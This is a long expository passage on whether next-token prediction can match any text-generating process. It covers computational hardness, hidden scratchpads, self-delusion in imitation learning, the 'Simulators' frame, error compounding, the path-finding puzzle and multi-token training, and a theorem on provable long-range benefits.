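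*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* states this as a formal result about documents of a given length. Each document contains a product and its two factors, which are random primes, and is padded with spaces to the full length. The result assumes that any fast method has at most a 1 per cent chance of factoring the product of two random primes once the primes are long enough. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Cryptographers often make this kind of assumption, though nobody has proved it.

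A fast program can produce these documents with exactly the right probabilities by choosing the primes first. But if a next-token model has to compute each step quickly from the text alone, then for long enough documents its distribution differs from the true one by at least 0.99. This measure, the statistical distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so 1 would mean that they had nothing in common. (The paper's main theorem is more favourable to next-token prediction, but it concerns tests of limited power.)

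The difficulty comes from the order of the text. A sampler that wrote "89 × 97 = 8633" from left to right would only have to multiply. The chain rule allows either order, but sampling can be easy in one order and computationally infeasible in the other.

A text-only sampler could write true sentences of this kind by letting the first digits of the product determine its factors. Suppose the product should have about 100 digits. The sampler writes the first 25 at random, then uses a fixed recipe to turn them into two 50-digit primes whose product begins with those digits. It writes the rest of the product, and when it reaches the factors, it runs the recipe again on the same 25 digits. Every sentence will be true, but the sampler can produce only about 10²⁵ of the roughly 3 × 10⁹⁵ products of two 50-digit primes, so it would miss nearly all the sentences that Nadia might write. It would also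 fail if somebody else supplied the product.

### A more general limit

Factoring might turn out to be easy, so here is an example that depends on a weaker assumption. Suppose Nadia sets 100 switches at random. She writes a long list of conditions that her settings satisfy, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 40 is on", and then writes down the settings. She can easily check each condition against the switches. A text-only sampler has to avoid writing a list that no settings could satisfy, and then find settings that satisfy the whole list.

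This is the satisfiability problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of it. That is equivalent to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but can't always find quickly. Assuming this conjecture, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that there is a fast next-token model, and a fast test of its texts, such that no fast next-token model can produce exactly the texts that pass. The result concerns which texts a model can produce at all, so allowing small errors in their frequencies would not help.

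*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) cites a 2021 warning by Lin and colleagues that a next-token model may have to be much slower or much larger. A larger model could avoid some computation by storing answers. But a table covering every pair of 50-digit primes would need about 3 × 10⁹⁵ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Limits on memory and computing time weaken the earlier conclusion that no test on finished sequences can distinguish a process from its sampler. The conclusion still holds if the sampler has unlimited time. But suppose somebody writes down a 600-digit number and its two prime factors within a minute. If factoring is as hard as people think, we can infer from the output and the time taken that they knew the factors before they wrote the product.

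### Is it harder to predict a text than to write it?

A program trained to predict human writing can need more ability than the humans who wrote it. With a computer's help, a person can quickly write a sentence that gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, but a program that could predict the ending could break some of the encryption that banks have used. Another example is a list of passwords, each preceded by its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. Anyone can make such a list, but predicting a strong password from its hash requires reversing the hash.

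More ordinary texts can have the same feature. A chemist who mixes two substances can write "the solution turned blue" after looking at the flask. Someone predicting that sentence from only the description of the method has to work out what would happen. The chemist may not have known beforehand, so a good prediction requires more knowledge of chemistry than writing the report did.

A lack of computing time is different from a lack of information. A text-only sampler can't be sure of the nurse's thermometer reading however long it computes, but it may be quite easy for it to draw a temperature with the right probabilities. The product of two primes determines its factors, so the right distribution puts probability 1 on a single answer, and only a lack of computing time can keep the sampler from finding it. The chemist's report may involve some of both.

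A task can have no upper limit on its difficulty and still be easy to do fairly well. A model that can't factor anything can still predict the words "The prime factors of", the multiplication sign, the approximate length of each factor, and that a long prime will end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. It will do badly on the other digits of the factors, but these are a tiny part of what people write. We therefore can't infer how capable a model is from how hard it would be to get a perfect score.

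Language models also aren't special in this respect. If the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, as predictive coding holds, then predicting it perfectly would also require understanding everything that affects what a person sees and hears. Nobody concludes from this that people understand all this. Brains and language models both have limited resources, and how close each comes to such an understanding is an empirical question.

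### Next-step probabilities can look ahead

The probabilities for the next word can depend on what could come much later, although some critics say that a program that picks one word at a time can't plan. Suppose a comedian rates his four jokes, and the ratings add up to 16. He tells each joke with a probability proportional to its rating.

| opening | punchline | rating |
|---|---|---|
| trains | the guard | 9 |
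| trains | the sandwich | 1 |
| weather | the umbrella | 3 |
| weather | the neighbour | 3 |

A left-to-right sampler should begin with trains with probability 10/16, because the ratings of the jokes that begin that way add up to 10. It should then choose the guard with probability 9/10, which gives the whole joke the correct probability, 10/16 × 9/10 = 9/16. The sampler is more likely to begin with trains because of how good the possible punchlines are, although it has not yet chosen one.

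An energy-based model rates whole sequences. In the notation of *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), each sequence x has an energy U(x) and a weight e^(−U(x)), so a lower energy means a larger weight. The probability of x is its weight divided by Z, the sum of the weights of all possible sequences.

We can convert such a model exactly into next-token probabilities. Let Z(h) be the total weight of all the sequences that begin with the history h. The probability that token a comes next is then

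P(a | h) = Z(h, a) / Z(h),

where Z(h, a) is the total for sequences that begin with h followed by a. Multiplying these ratios along a sequence makes the totals cancel, as they did in the proof of the chain rule. We can also go the other way. If we have next-token probabilities, we multiply them to get the probability of each sequence and take the negative logarithm as its energy, which makes Z equal to 1. Any plan that we can express by rating whole texts therefore has an exact counterpart in next-token probabilities.

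Most of the computation goes into the totals. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, Z(h) is a sum over about 10⁹⁴ continuations. If the rating depends only on how well each token goes with the one before it, a program can start at the end and work backwards one position at a time, reusing the totals it has already found, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ steps. But most things we want from a text, such as a joke that works or a proof without mistakes, depend on more than pairs of neighbouring tokens, so this shortcut doesn't work for them.

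The same sums appear if we already have a next-token model and want to control what it writes. Fixing the beginning of a text is easy, because the model continues from there. To get a particular ending, we need to know at each step the total probability of all the continuations that reach it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that, in general, no short summary of the text so far is enough to compute these totals. It also proves that deciding whether any text of a given length has at least a given probability is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. So some simple questions about whole texts are hard to answer even when every next-step probability is quick to compute.

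Real systems have to approximate. The model in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* produces one token at a time, but it examines some possible continuations before assigning probabilities. On several tasks it did better than ordinary models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Ordinary models may also learn to estimate how good the possible endings are without listing any, and the early preferences in Qwen3 are at least consistent with this.

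### Writing down the private steps

Nadia's method suggests a solution that needs much less computation, which is to give the sampler a scratchpad that the reader doesn't see. The sampler writes 89 and 97 on the scratchpad, then their product, and then writes the visible sentence. Each token is easy to produce from the hidden and visible tokens before it, and the visible sentences have exactly the right probabilities. So a next-token sampler can generate the prime-number documents efficiently, as long as the history it samples from includes the hidden tokens.

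Shanahan and colleagues mention the same solution for twenty questions, where a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue or encode it in the visible conversation. The notes in the Hangman experiment stored the secret word and were typically under 100 tokens long. Baldelli and colleagues also tried keeping all of a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which worked well in Hangman but took up about ten times as much space as the notes. They point out that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning after each turn, so a chatbot that picks a word while reasoning about its first reply may have lost it by the second.

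A model can also use a scratchpad to keep track of something that changes. For their third test, Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, makes a copy of them, moves some around, sets one aside and removes others until one is left. If it follows the instructions, the last number always equals the one it set aside. DeepSeek-V3 got this right in 4 of 150 attempts when it had to answer immediately, and in 48 of 150 when asked to reason in writing. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150. Huang and colleagues call this a bypass, because the numbers are now in the text instead of inside the model. That is a fair description of the model, but people also rely on written notes when they do long division.

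Written steps give a sampler more time as well as more memory, since the model runs again for every token. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) shows that cutting out intermediate steps can also make a problem computationally hard to learn. In one example, the model has to say whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a long string is odd or even, and must learn from examples which positions count. For some standard learning methods, the work needed to learn the answer directly grows exponentially with the length of the string. A model that also sees a running result after each digit has a much simpler rule to learn at each step.

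Even with a scratchpad, some next-step probabilities are hard to compute. If Nadia's brother gives the sampler a 600-digit product and asks for the factors, the sampler has no earlier choice to look up and must factor the number, which Nadia couldn't do either. The scratchpad lets the sampler write such sentences itself with about as much computation as Nadia uses, but doesn't let it complete other people's as easily.

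In general, if every step of a process, including the private ones, takes little memory and computing time, then a sampler that records all of those steps can reproduce the process with little of either. To build that sampler, we have to know what the private steps are. We know them for the secret number and the two primes because we made up those examples, but we can't learn a person's private steps from the record of their visible actions.

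## Does predicting a person amount to acting like one?

Before acting, a person often sees something that never enters the record. Suppose Nadia plays a game in which a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A peephole shows her where it is, so she always opens the winning door. The organisers record only which door she opens and what she finds. The records show that she always finds the prize, half the time behind the left door and half the time behind the right.

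Now we train an imitator on these records and let it play without the peephole. It opens each door half the time, as Nadia did, so someone who counted only how often each door was opened would see no difference. But it finds the prize in only half its games, whereas Nadia always found it.

The imitator also predicts the prize's location wrongly. After opening the left door, it gives probability 1 to the prize being there, because in the records Nadia found the prize every time she opened that door. The true probability is 1/2. If it had opened the right door instead, it would have given probability 1 to the prize being behind that one.

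The equivalence still holds, because a sampler that generated whole games, including the chosen door and what was behind it, would reproduce the records exactly. But in a real game, the imitator only chooses the door, and the world determines what is behind it. We earlier split an interaction into factors for the agent's actions and factors for its surroundings. The factors for the surroundings carry over to a new player only if the record includes everything that influenced both the old player's choices and what happened next. The position of the prize influenced both, and the record leaves it out. Nadia's bad nights didn't cause this problem, because they affected only her drink and her journey, and the sampler produced both.

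### Conditioning and intervening

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same game with two boxes, one of which contains a frog. It distinguishes two ways of taking an action into account. Conditioning on an action means treating it as something we observed, so it is evidence about whatever led to it. Intervening, written do(action), means treating it as something we brought about, so it is evidence only about its effects.

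We condition on "opens left" by multiplying the starting probability of each prize position by the probability that Nadia would open the left door if the prize were there. This gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for the left and 1/2 × 0 = 0 for the right, which rescale to 1 and 0. To intervene, we drop the factor for how Nadia chooses, because she didn't choose this door. The probabilities stay at 1/2 and 1/2 until the door opens.

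Ortega and colleagues use "self-delusion" for the mistake of conditioning where one should intervene. Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the imitator can see the prize, because its choice of door then adds no information. The right answer also depends on what causes what. If the organisers waited for the player's choice and then put the prize behind that door, the imitator would be right to expect a prize every time.

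The mistake can persist over many rounds. Another of their examples has five slot machines. The best pays out on 75 per cent of pulls and each of the others on 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The imitator has these figures but no information about which machine is best, so it starts by giving each a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it pulls machine 3 first.

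| result of the first pull | probability that machine 3 is best, conditioning on the pull | the same, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| doesn't pay out | 0.33 | 0.08 |

An imitator that conditions becomes more confident in machine 3 even when the machine doesn't pay, because it counts its own arbitrary pull as an expert's choice. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. With conditioning, the imitator settled on the best machine in one run, pulled the same inferior machine 19 times in another, and mostly pulled a different inferior machine in the third. With intervening, it was mostly pulling the best machine by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic in the table explains the pattern.

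*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has to state who wrote a research paper, lacks that information, and happens to output "Maxwell". In text written by people, a named author is good evidence of who wrote the paper, because the writer has usually seen it. If the model's next-step probabilities give its own guess the same weight, it will go on to write as though Maxwell's authorship were established. The effect is small when the rest of the text already reveals what an informed writer would have known.

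### Learning to discount one's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a correction called counterfactual teaching. The imitator makes its own choice, and that choice goes into the history. The expert, who can see the hidden information, then says what she would have done, and the training adjusts the imitator towards her answer. Over many games, the imitator's blind choices are unrelated to where the prize is, so it learns not to draw conclusions about the prize from them, but it still learns from what it finds behind the doors.

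If the history records whether the imitator or someone else performed each action, the same action counts as a different token in each case. With two possible actions, there are 2³ = 8 three-step histories without this information and 4³ = 64 with it. The equivalence still holds, because we decide what goes into the history.

Recordings of the expert can't replace her answers. If she opened the left door in a recorded game and the imitator opens the right one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. We could switch to a recording in which she opened the right door, but the prize was behind a different door in that game. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because each shows only what followed her own choices. Ortega and colleagues conclude that we need assumptions about the hidden information, and in 2021 they regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

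*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that in many applications there is no expert to ask. It proposes an imitator that uses the history to infer what the expert probably saw. This may help when earlier events contain clues, but an imitator making a single choice between two doors has no evidence of which one hides the prize.

### A predictor that underrates itself

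Douglas and colleagues describe a second failure, which can happen even when the record is complete. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A diamond is therefore the best first move if the player then chooses two more.

Suppose we train a predictor on players who choose at random and then ask it what winning players do. A random player who starts with a diamond wins 1/4 of the time, and one who starts with a heart wins 1/2 of the time. Twice as many winners started with a heart as with a diamond, so the predictor starts with a diamond with probability only 1/3. But if it did start with a diamond, it would always choose two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did. Its probabilities are exactly right for the random players but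 a bad guide to its own chances of winning. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

Their remedy for both failures is to train the model on its own actions and the results of those actions. In the card game, we let the predictor play and then train it on the games it wins. Each round of this doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. They prove that this process approaches a best possible policy if the starting policy gives every move some chance and the game has a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and moves, and an all-or-nothing reward. Reinforcement learning in post-training also trains a model on its own outputs, so it could have a similar effect.

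The researchers tested the remedy for self-delusion on a small network that had to open a padlock with 15 switches. It learned from experts who always knew the code, but five of the correct settings changed from game to game and were hidden from the network. The researchers measured the gap between the network's predicted chance of success and its true chance. Training on its own attempts, with failures marked as such, reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, as we should expect, because practice can correct false confidence without revealing the hidden settings.

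To test incoherence, they trained another small network on every possible game of noughts and crosses and asked it for winning moves against a random opponent. When it moved first, two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But their measure of incoherence rose from 4.48 to 4.63. This doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the long run, but the experiment doesn't show that the better play came from greater coherence.

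### What current models do with their own mistakes

More recent experiments have examined how larger models react to their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. They then altered the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They scored each new step separately, so a model could still get full marks by adding correctly to a wrong total.

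The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made at the hundredth turn. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 had the same weakness, although they were nearly perfect when the history was correct. Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Another possible reason is that the software removes the earlier reasoning from the history. They found some support for this second explanation, because removing earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first.

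This isn't quite self-delusion, since the models had the list and nothing relevant was hidden from them. But a history full of wrong sums is good evidence that its author is careless, so anyone predicting that author should expect another wrong sum, while a model that has to produce correct sums should ignore that evidence.

A similar problem appears in tasks like the slot machines. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a frequency bias, in which a model repeats the most common action in its history regardless of the reward. The paper attributes this to training on existing text and proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy. Google's Gemma 2 27B avoided this bias but was greedy, choosing the best option it had already tried and exploring too little. So some poor decisions may have causes other than a model's confusion about its own actions.

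### Predicting choices and making them

Psychologists encounter the difference between predicting and acting when they test models of human choice. Suppose Nadia chooses between two slot machines 100 times. She picks the left one 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one for the remaining 45. The rule "she will repeat her last choice" predicts 98 of her last 99 choices correctly, because each prediction starts from what she actually did, including her switch to the right machine. But if we use the rule to generate every choice after her first, the result is the left machine every time.

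Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder version of this in Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in 160 experiments. In one of these experiments, people had either one or six free choices between two slot machines. They explored more with six choices left, because they had time to use what they learned. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a model designed for such tasks, but when it continued from its own choices, it didn't explore more with six choices left than with one.

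*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment, describing the data that models like Centaur generate as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. It still recommends continually checking such simulators against human data they weren't trained on. Both assessments can be right, since a model may produce convincing data in many tasks but miss the effect that a particular experiment was designed to measure.

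Centaur failed for a different reason than the imitator did with the doors. Participants in these experiments couldn't see which machine would pay, so a sampler with exactly the right next-step probabilities would have behaved as they did. Centaur's probabilities must have been wrong somewhere, perhaps after sequences of choices that people rarely make. The imitator would fail even if it had learned the records perfectly.

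### Agreement on the record and agreement as policies

A record fixes next-step probabilities only for histories that occur in it. Nadia's mornings couldn't show how she would travel after drinking juice, because the record included no mornings when she drank it. Similarly, if the city opens a tram line, two programs that both matched ten years of her commuting may differ on the first morning, when one may select the tram and the other the bus.

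Two systems agree on the record if they have the same next-step distribution after every recorded history, and they agree as policies if this holds after every possible history. Agreement as policies implies agreement on the record, but not the other way round. One proof in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs a model that matches an agent's observed interactions exactly and fills in the unobserved outcomes with extreme values, so the observations alone can't rule it out.

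The difference matters a great deal for language, because most conversations soon reach a history that no record contains.

To call a model "equivalent to a human", we would need its policy to match the human's, at least in the situations where we want to rely on the claim. These include situations that the model's own actions create. The model would also need access to the same observations, since a policy that uses the peephole can't be carried out without one. And we would have to say which human we meant, because Nadia and her brother have different policies. A weaker, more sensible claim is that the model's behaviour stays within the range of what people would do. This still covers new situations, so a match with existing text can't establish it. We would have to test the model in situations that nobody has recorded.

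The retort "so do you" doesn't depend on either kind of agreement, since it would be true even if people and language models had completely different distributions.

### Is the predictor the character?

The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that we should distinguish a predictor from the characters it produces. The essay compares a model trained to predict text to a law of physics. The same law governs a falling rock and a person pursuing a goal, but the law doesn't have the person's goal. Likewise, a language model can write both a villain and the detective who catches him, and it makes little sense to ask which of them the model wants to win. In janus's terms, the model is a simulator and the characters are simulacra.

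The essay proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of its own power. For example, a good predictor of chess games should play badly when continuing a bad player's game. We therefore can't infer the model's abilities or aims from one character it simulates, just as we can't infer a novelist's opinions from one line of dialogue.

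Critics object that this adds little to saying that the model predicts the next token in its training text, and that it can mislead. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives the example of asking a model to write reviews of non-existent films in the voice of characters known for their honesty. We might expect a faithful simulation of these characters to say that they hadn't heard of the film, but the model writes the reviews anyway. Next-token prediction explains this, since a text that begins as a film review usually continues as one. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* adds that the model's probabilities cover many possible authors instead of a single person, and that a system can be very good at prediction but very bad at generating plausible behaviour. The example of repeated choices supports the second point.

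The criticism seems right about what the model will write next, because calling the model a simulator gives us no probabilities we didn't already have. The distinction is still useful when someone attributes a character's goals to the whole model. It is clearest for models like GPT-3, the main subject of the essay, which were trained only to predict text.

Post-training may blur the distinction between predicting a person and acting like one. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five post-trained models read their own and one another's answers, and measured each model's certainty by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than any other model's. A version of Llama 3.1 70B trained only to predict text showed no such difference. The effect also appeared when all the models played a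 pirate, though Llama was most certain when reading text it had written as its usual assistant character.

In another test, the user asked the model to think of a food, and the researchers began its reply with "Haggis is". The post-trained Llama was less certain about the rest of the reply than when the user had asked about haggis, while the version without post-training was more certain. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret such results as a shift from simulating a character to "enaction", in which the model treats the character's words as its own actions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related finding, that Claude models usually disown words researchers put into their replies.

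A model must be able to recognise its own words before it can treat them as interventions, and these experiments suggest that some models can. *From Simulation to Enaction* tested models well behind the best available on simple prompts, and it didn't include long tasks in which a model's own words alternate with material from elsewhere. Greater certainty after its own words also doesn't show that a model has avoided self-delusion, because the imitator at the two doors was more certain after its own action than it should have been.

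## Can training on next-step prediction reach every behaviour it can represent?

Some people use the equivalence to argue that next-token predictors can plan, an argument Bachmann and Nagarajan call the "chain-rule-of-probability defense". They accept the mathematics but point out that it concerns only what a predictor can represent. Training still has to find the right predictor among all the others that the same network could become.

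A model could fall short because small errors in its next-step probabilities build up over a long answer, or because training never brought those probabilities close to the right ones.

### Do small errors build up?

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step. Its chance of completing 200 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so about 87 per cent of its 200-step answers would contain an error. Fewer than one in 20,000 of its 1,000-step answers would be error-free. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun as the most-cited version of this objection.

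Miranda accepts the algebra but notes that it makes three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and the model can't recover from them. Any of these could be false:

- **A constant rate.** If the model makes errors only in the first 50 steps, while it is choosing an approach, about 39 per cent of its answers contain an error, whether they are 200 or 2,000 steps long.
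- **Independence.** If 2 per cent of answers go wrong at half of their steps and the rest are flawless, the average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 98 per cent of answers contain no error. Dependence can also make things worse, as it did when Sinha and colleagues' models made more mistakes after reading their earlier ones.
- **No recovery.** Suppose that whenever the model is off track, it has a 20 per cent chance at each step of noticing and correcting the problem. In the long run it is off track 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2), or about 5 per cent, of the time. About 95 per cent of its answers then end on track, however long they are.

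In the last case, most long answers would still contain an error. This is serious if every token must be right, but it matters much less if the model is working towards a proof and can discard a bad line. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems that use a proof checker, but he reports no data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan have a different reason for thinking the objection misses the main problem. A model whose errors build up may still predict a good next step almost every time, so software that checks its work and backtracks could correct the answer, but that software can't recover a plan the model never learned.

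### A puzzle that training fails to solve

To show that training itself can fail, they designed a very simple puzzle. Several paths lead away from a starting point and never meet again. The model reads a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and then has to write the path that ends at the goal. Here is a small example with two paths:

20→31, 7→3, 12→40, 7→5, 3→12, 5→20. Start: 7. Goal: 31.

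The answer is 7, 5, 20, 31. The only difficult step is choosing 5, because two connections leave 7. It's easiest to find by working backwards, since 31 comes from 20, 20 from 5, and 5 from 7.

During training, the model receives the true earlier steps as input each time it predicts a number. To predict 20 after "7, 5", it only needs to find the connection that starts with 5. It can find 31 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

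Once the model has learned the shortcut, it predicts the later steps perfectly and learns nothing more from them. Only the first choice, the 5, could still train it to work backwards. That choice requires combining several look-ups, and getting only some of them right is no better than guessing, so training has no partial improvement to build on. With ten candidate operations for each of four look-ups, for example, the model would have to find the one combination in 10,000 that works. Under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the first step this way provably grows exponentially with the length of the path.

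The researchers trained models on 200,000 of these puzzles and tested them on new ones of the same shape with different numbers. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly, which suggests that they had memorised the first steps. On new puzzles with d paths, they chose the right one only about 1/d of the time, or 50 per cent for two paths and 20 per cent for five. This happened with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, including a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text. It also happened with Mamba, which has a different design. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

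The researchers then had the models write the path in reverse, as 31, 20, 5, 7. Each number has only one possible predecessor, so no step requires looking ahead, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. Reversing the order greatly changed what training could find, even though a sampler can represent the same behaviour in either order.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect the problem extends to harder tasks, such as writing stories. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. Its author probably had to think of the backstory first, but a model could learn to write plausible resolutions from the preceding text without learning to plan a conflict around a backstory. They didn't test this, and the puzzle is weak evidence for it, because stories contain many clues that a list of random numbers lacks.

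### Small changes that let models learn it

Later experiments confirm the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found accuracy at chance level. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) increased the training data, but accuracy on two-path puzzles stayed at 50 per cent.

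They then changed only the training objective, so that the model had to predict the next two tokens at each point instead of one. With 500,000 training examples, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The model still produced its answers one token at a time, so it was as much a next-token predictor in the input–output sense as the model that failed.

The same change helped on a version of the satisfiability problem, where the model has to find switch settings that meet a list of conditions. Training on the next token alone gave 10 per cent accuracy, and training on the next seven gave 87 per cent. The improvement was much smaller in a number puzzle called Countdown, from 60 to 65 per cent. Predicting several tokens isn't always enough. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that it failed on puzzles with five paths of length five, while a model trained to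 predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly.

The most direct reply is *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), which shows that ordinary next-token training can succeed if the examples are changed slightly. One change that worked was letting the goal be any point along the path instead of only its end. Some goals are then one step from the start, some are two, and so on, so the model can learn short look-ups before combining them into long ones. Mixing paths of different lengths also worked, as did hiding some of the true earlier steps.

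The shortcut was still available in several of these versions, so it can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that the original puzzle is hard to learn because it can't be broken into easier parts. He also doubts that the puzzle is about planning. In one experiment, the model first had to list the start and end of every path, which requires following connections but not choosing between paths. The model learned the task in only 4 of 80 attempts.

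His results refute the claim that next-token training can't solve this puzzle at all. But none of his methods worked reliably as the puzzles grew, and he tested at most five paths with 15 points each. He also generated new puzzles throughout training, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan used a fixed set. When he used their settings, allowing any point on the path as the goal worked in only 3 of 20 attempts.

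In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also kept the usual network and objective. In some training examples, they inserted a later part of the path, between special markers, just before the difficult first choice. The table shows the share of new puzzles the models solved. In the last column, the model wrote its own guess at a later part of the path before answering.

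| puzzle | ordinary training | later steps inserted in training | same, writing a subgoal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 paths of length 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The subgoal works as a scratchpad, and it made a difference only on the longest paths. Bachmann has continued to work on alternatives. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to compute several steps ahead internally before choosing a token, and they report large improvements on mazes and Sudoku.

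So whether training finds a behaviour depends on the examples, the order of the tokens and the exact objective. The equivalence holds for both the versions that worked and those that failed, so no one could have used it to predict which would work.

### What follows if training succeeds completely?

Cao and Vempala prove a more encouraging result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (December 2025). It concerns tests for distinguishing a model's writing from the text it was trained on. A test takes the beginning of a genuine document and the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model, and outputs yes or no. For example, it might output yes when the continuation contains an incorrect sum. If it does so for 2 per cent of the genuine continuations and 9 per cent of the model's, its advantage is the difference, 0.07.

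To apply the theorem, we choose values for k and ε, where ε is the largest advantage we will tolerate, and set limits on the size and running time of the tests. Next, we find the network with the lowest next-token loss at one size, then at a slightly larger size, and stop when the loss barely improves. With a probability of at least 90 per cent, two sizes are enough and no test within the limits has an advantage greater than ε against the resulting model. If the tests have size at most ℓ, the model's size is at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, however long the documents are.

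The proof uses any successful test to improve the model. If a test has advantage a, we can build it into the model and make the continuations it flags less likely, which reduces the average loss per token by at least a²/4k. The new network is only slightly larger than the old one. So if moving to the larger size reduces the lowest possible loss by less than ε²/4k, no test with an advantage above ε can exist. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is 0.00025. The loss can't fall below zero, so it can fall by this much only a limited number of times, and most sizes will meet the condition. We don't need to know what the tests are, because minimising the loss rules them all out.

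This guarantee goes well beyond the chain rule, which doesn't determine how good a model's longer passages will be if its next-token probabilities are only approximately right. But each test starts from genuine text, so the guarantee covers only the k tokens that follow. k would have to be at least 200 to rule out a build-up of errors over a 200-token answer. The bound on the model's running time also grows exponentially with k, which is why the theorem is compatible with the difficulty of factoring.

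The theorem assumes that we can find the network with the lowest loss of any network of its size. In practice, engineers use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the loss but isn't guaranteed to find that network. The theorem is also about recurrent networks, which carry a working memory from one token to the next, but most current language models are transformers.

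This assumption explains why the theorem doesn't conflict with the path puzzle. The loss is averaged over all the puzzles that could occur, so memorising 200,000 of them is not enough. On a new puzzle with five paths, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6, on the first choice, whereas a model that works backwards has a loss of 0. Four times out of five, the guessing model's path would fail a simple test of whether it reaches the goal. Cao and Vempala's argument then implies that a somewhat larger recurrent network with a lower loss must exist. The experiments show that training can fail to find such improvements.

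Even with perfect next-token probabilities, a program still needs a method for choosing tokens. Suppose a model is naming a composer and gives "Johann" a probability of 0.6 and "Clara" 0.4. After "Johann", it gives "Bach" and "Strauss" 0.5 each, and after "Clara", it gives "Schumann" a probability of 1. A program that always picks the most likely next token will produce "Johann Bach" or "Johann Strauss", each of which has a probability of 0.3, although "Clara Schumann" has a probability of 0.4.

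Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, assume that training has found the true probabilities and compare ways of choosing tokens from them. Random sampling reproduces the true distribution, as the equivalence implies. But they prove that no method using only next-token probabilities is both fast and optimal for every distribution when the aim is to give the single best answer. So a model that imitates its training text perfectly could still be bad at giving correct answers.

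### Traces of the objective

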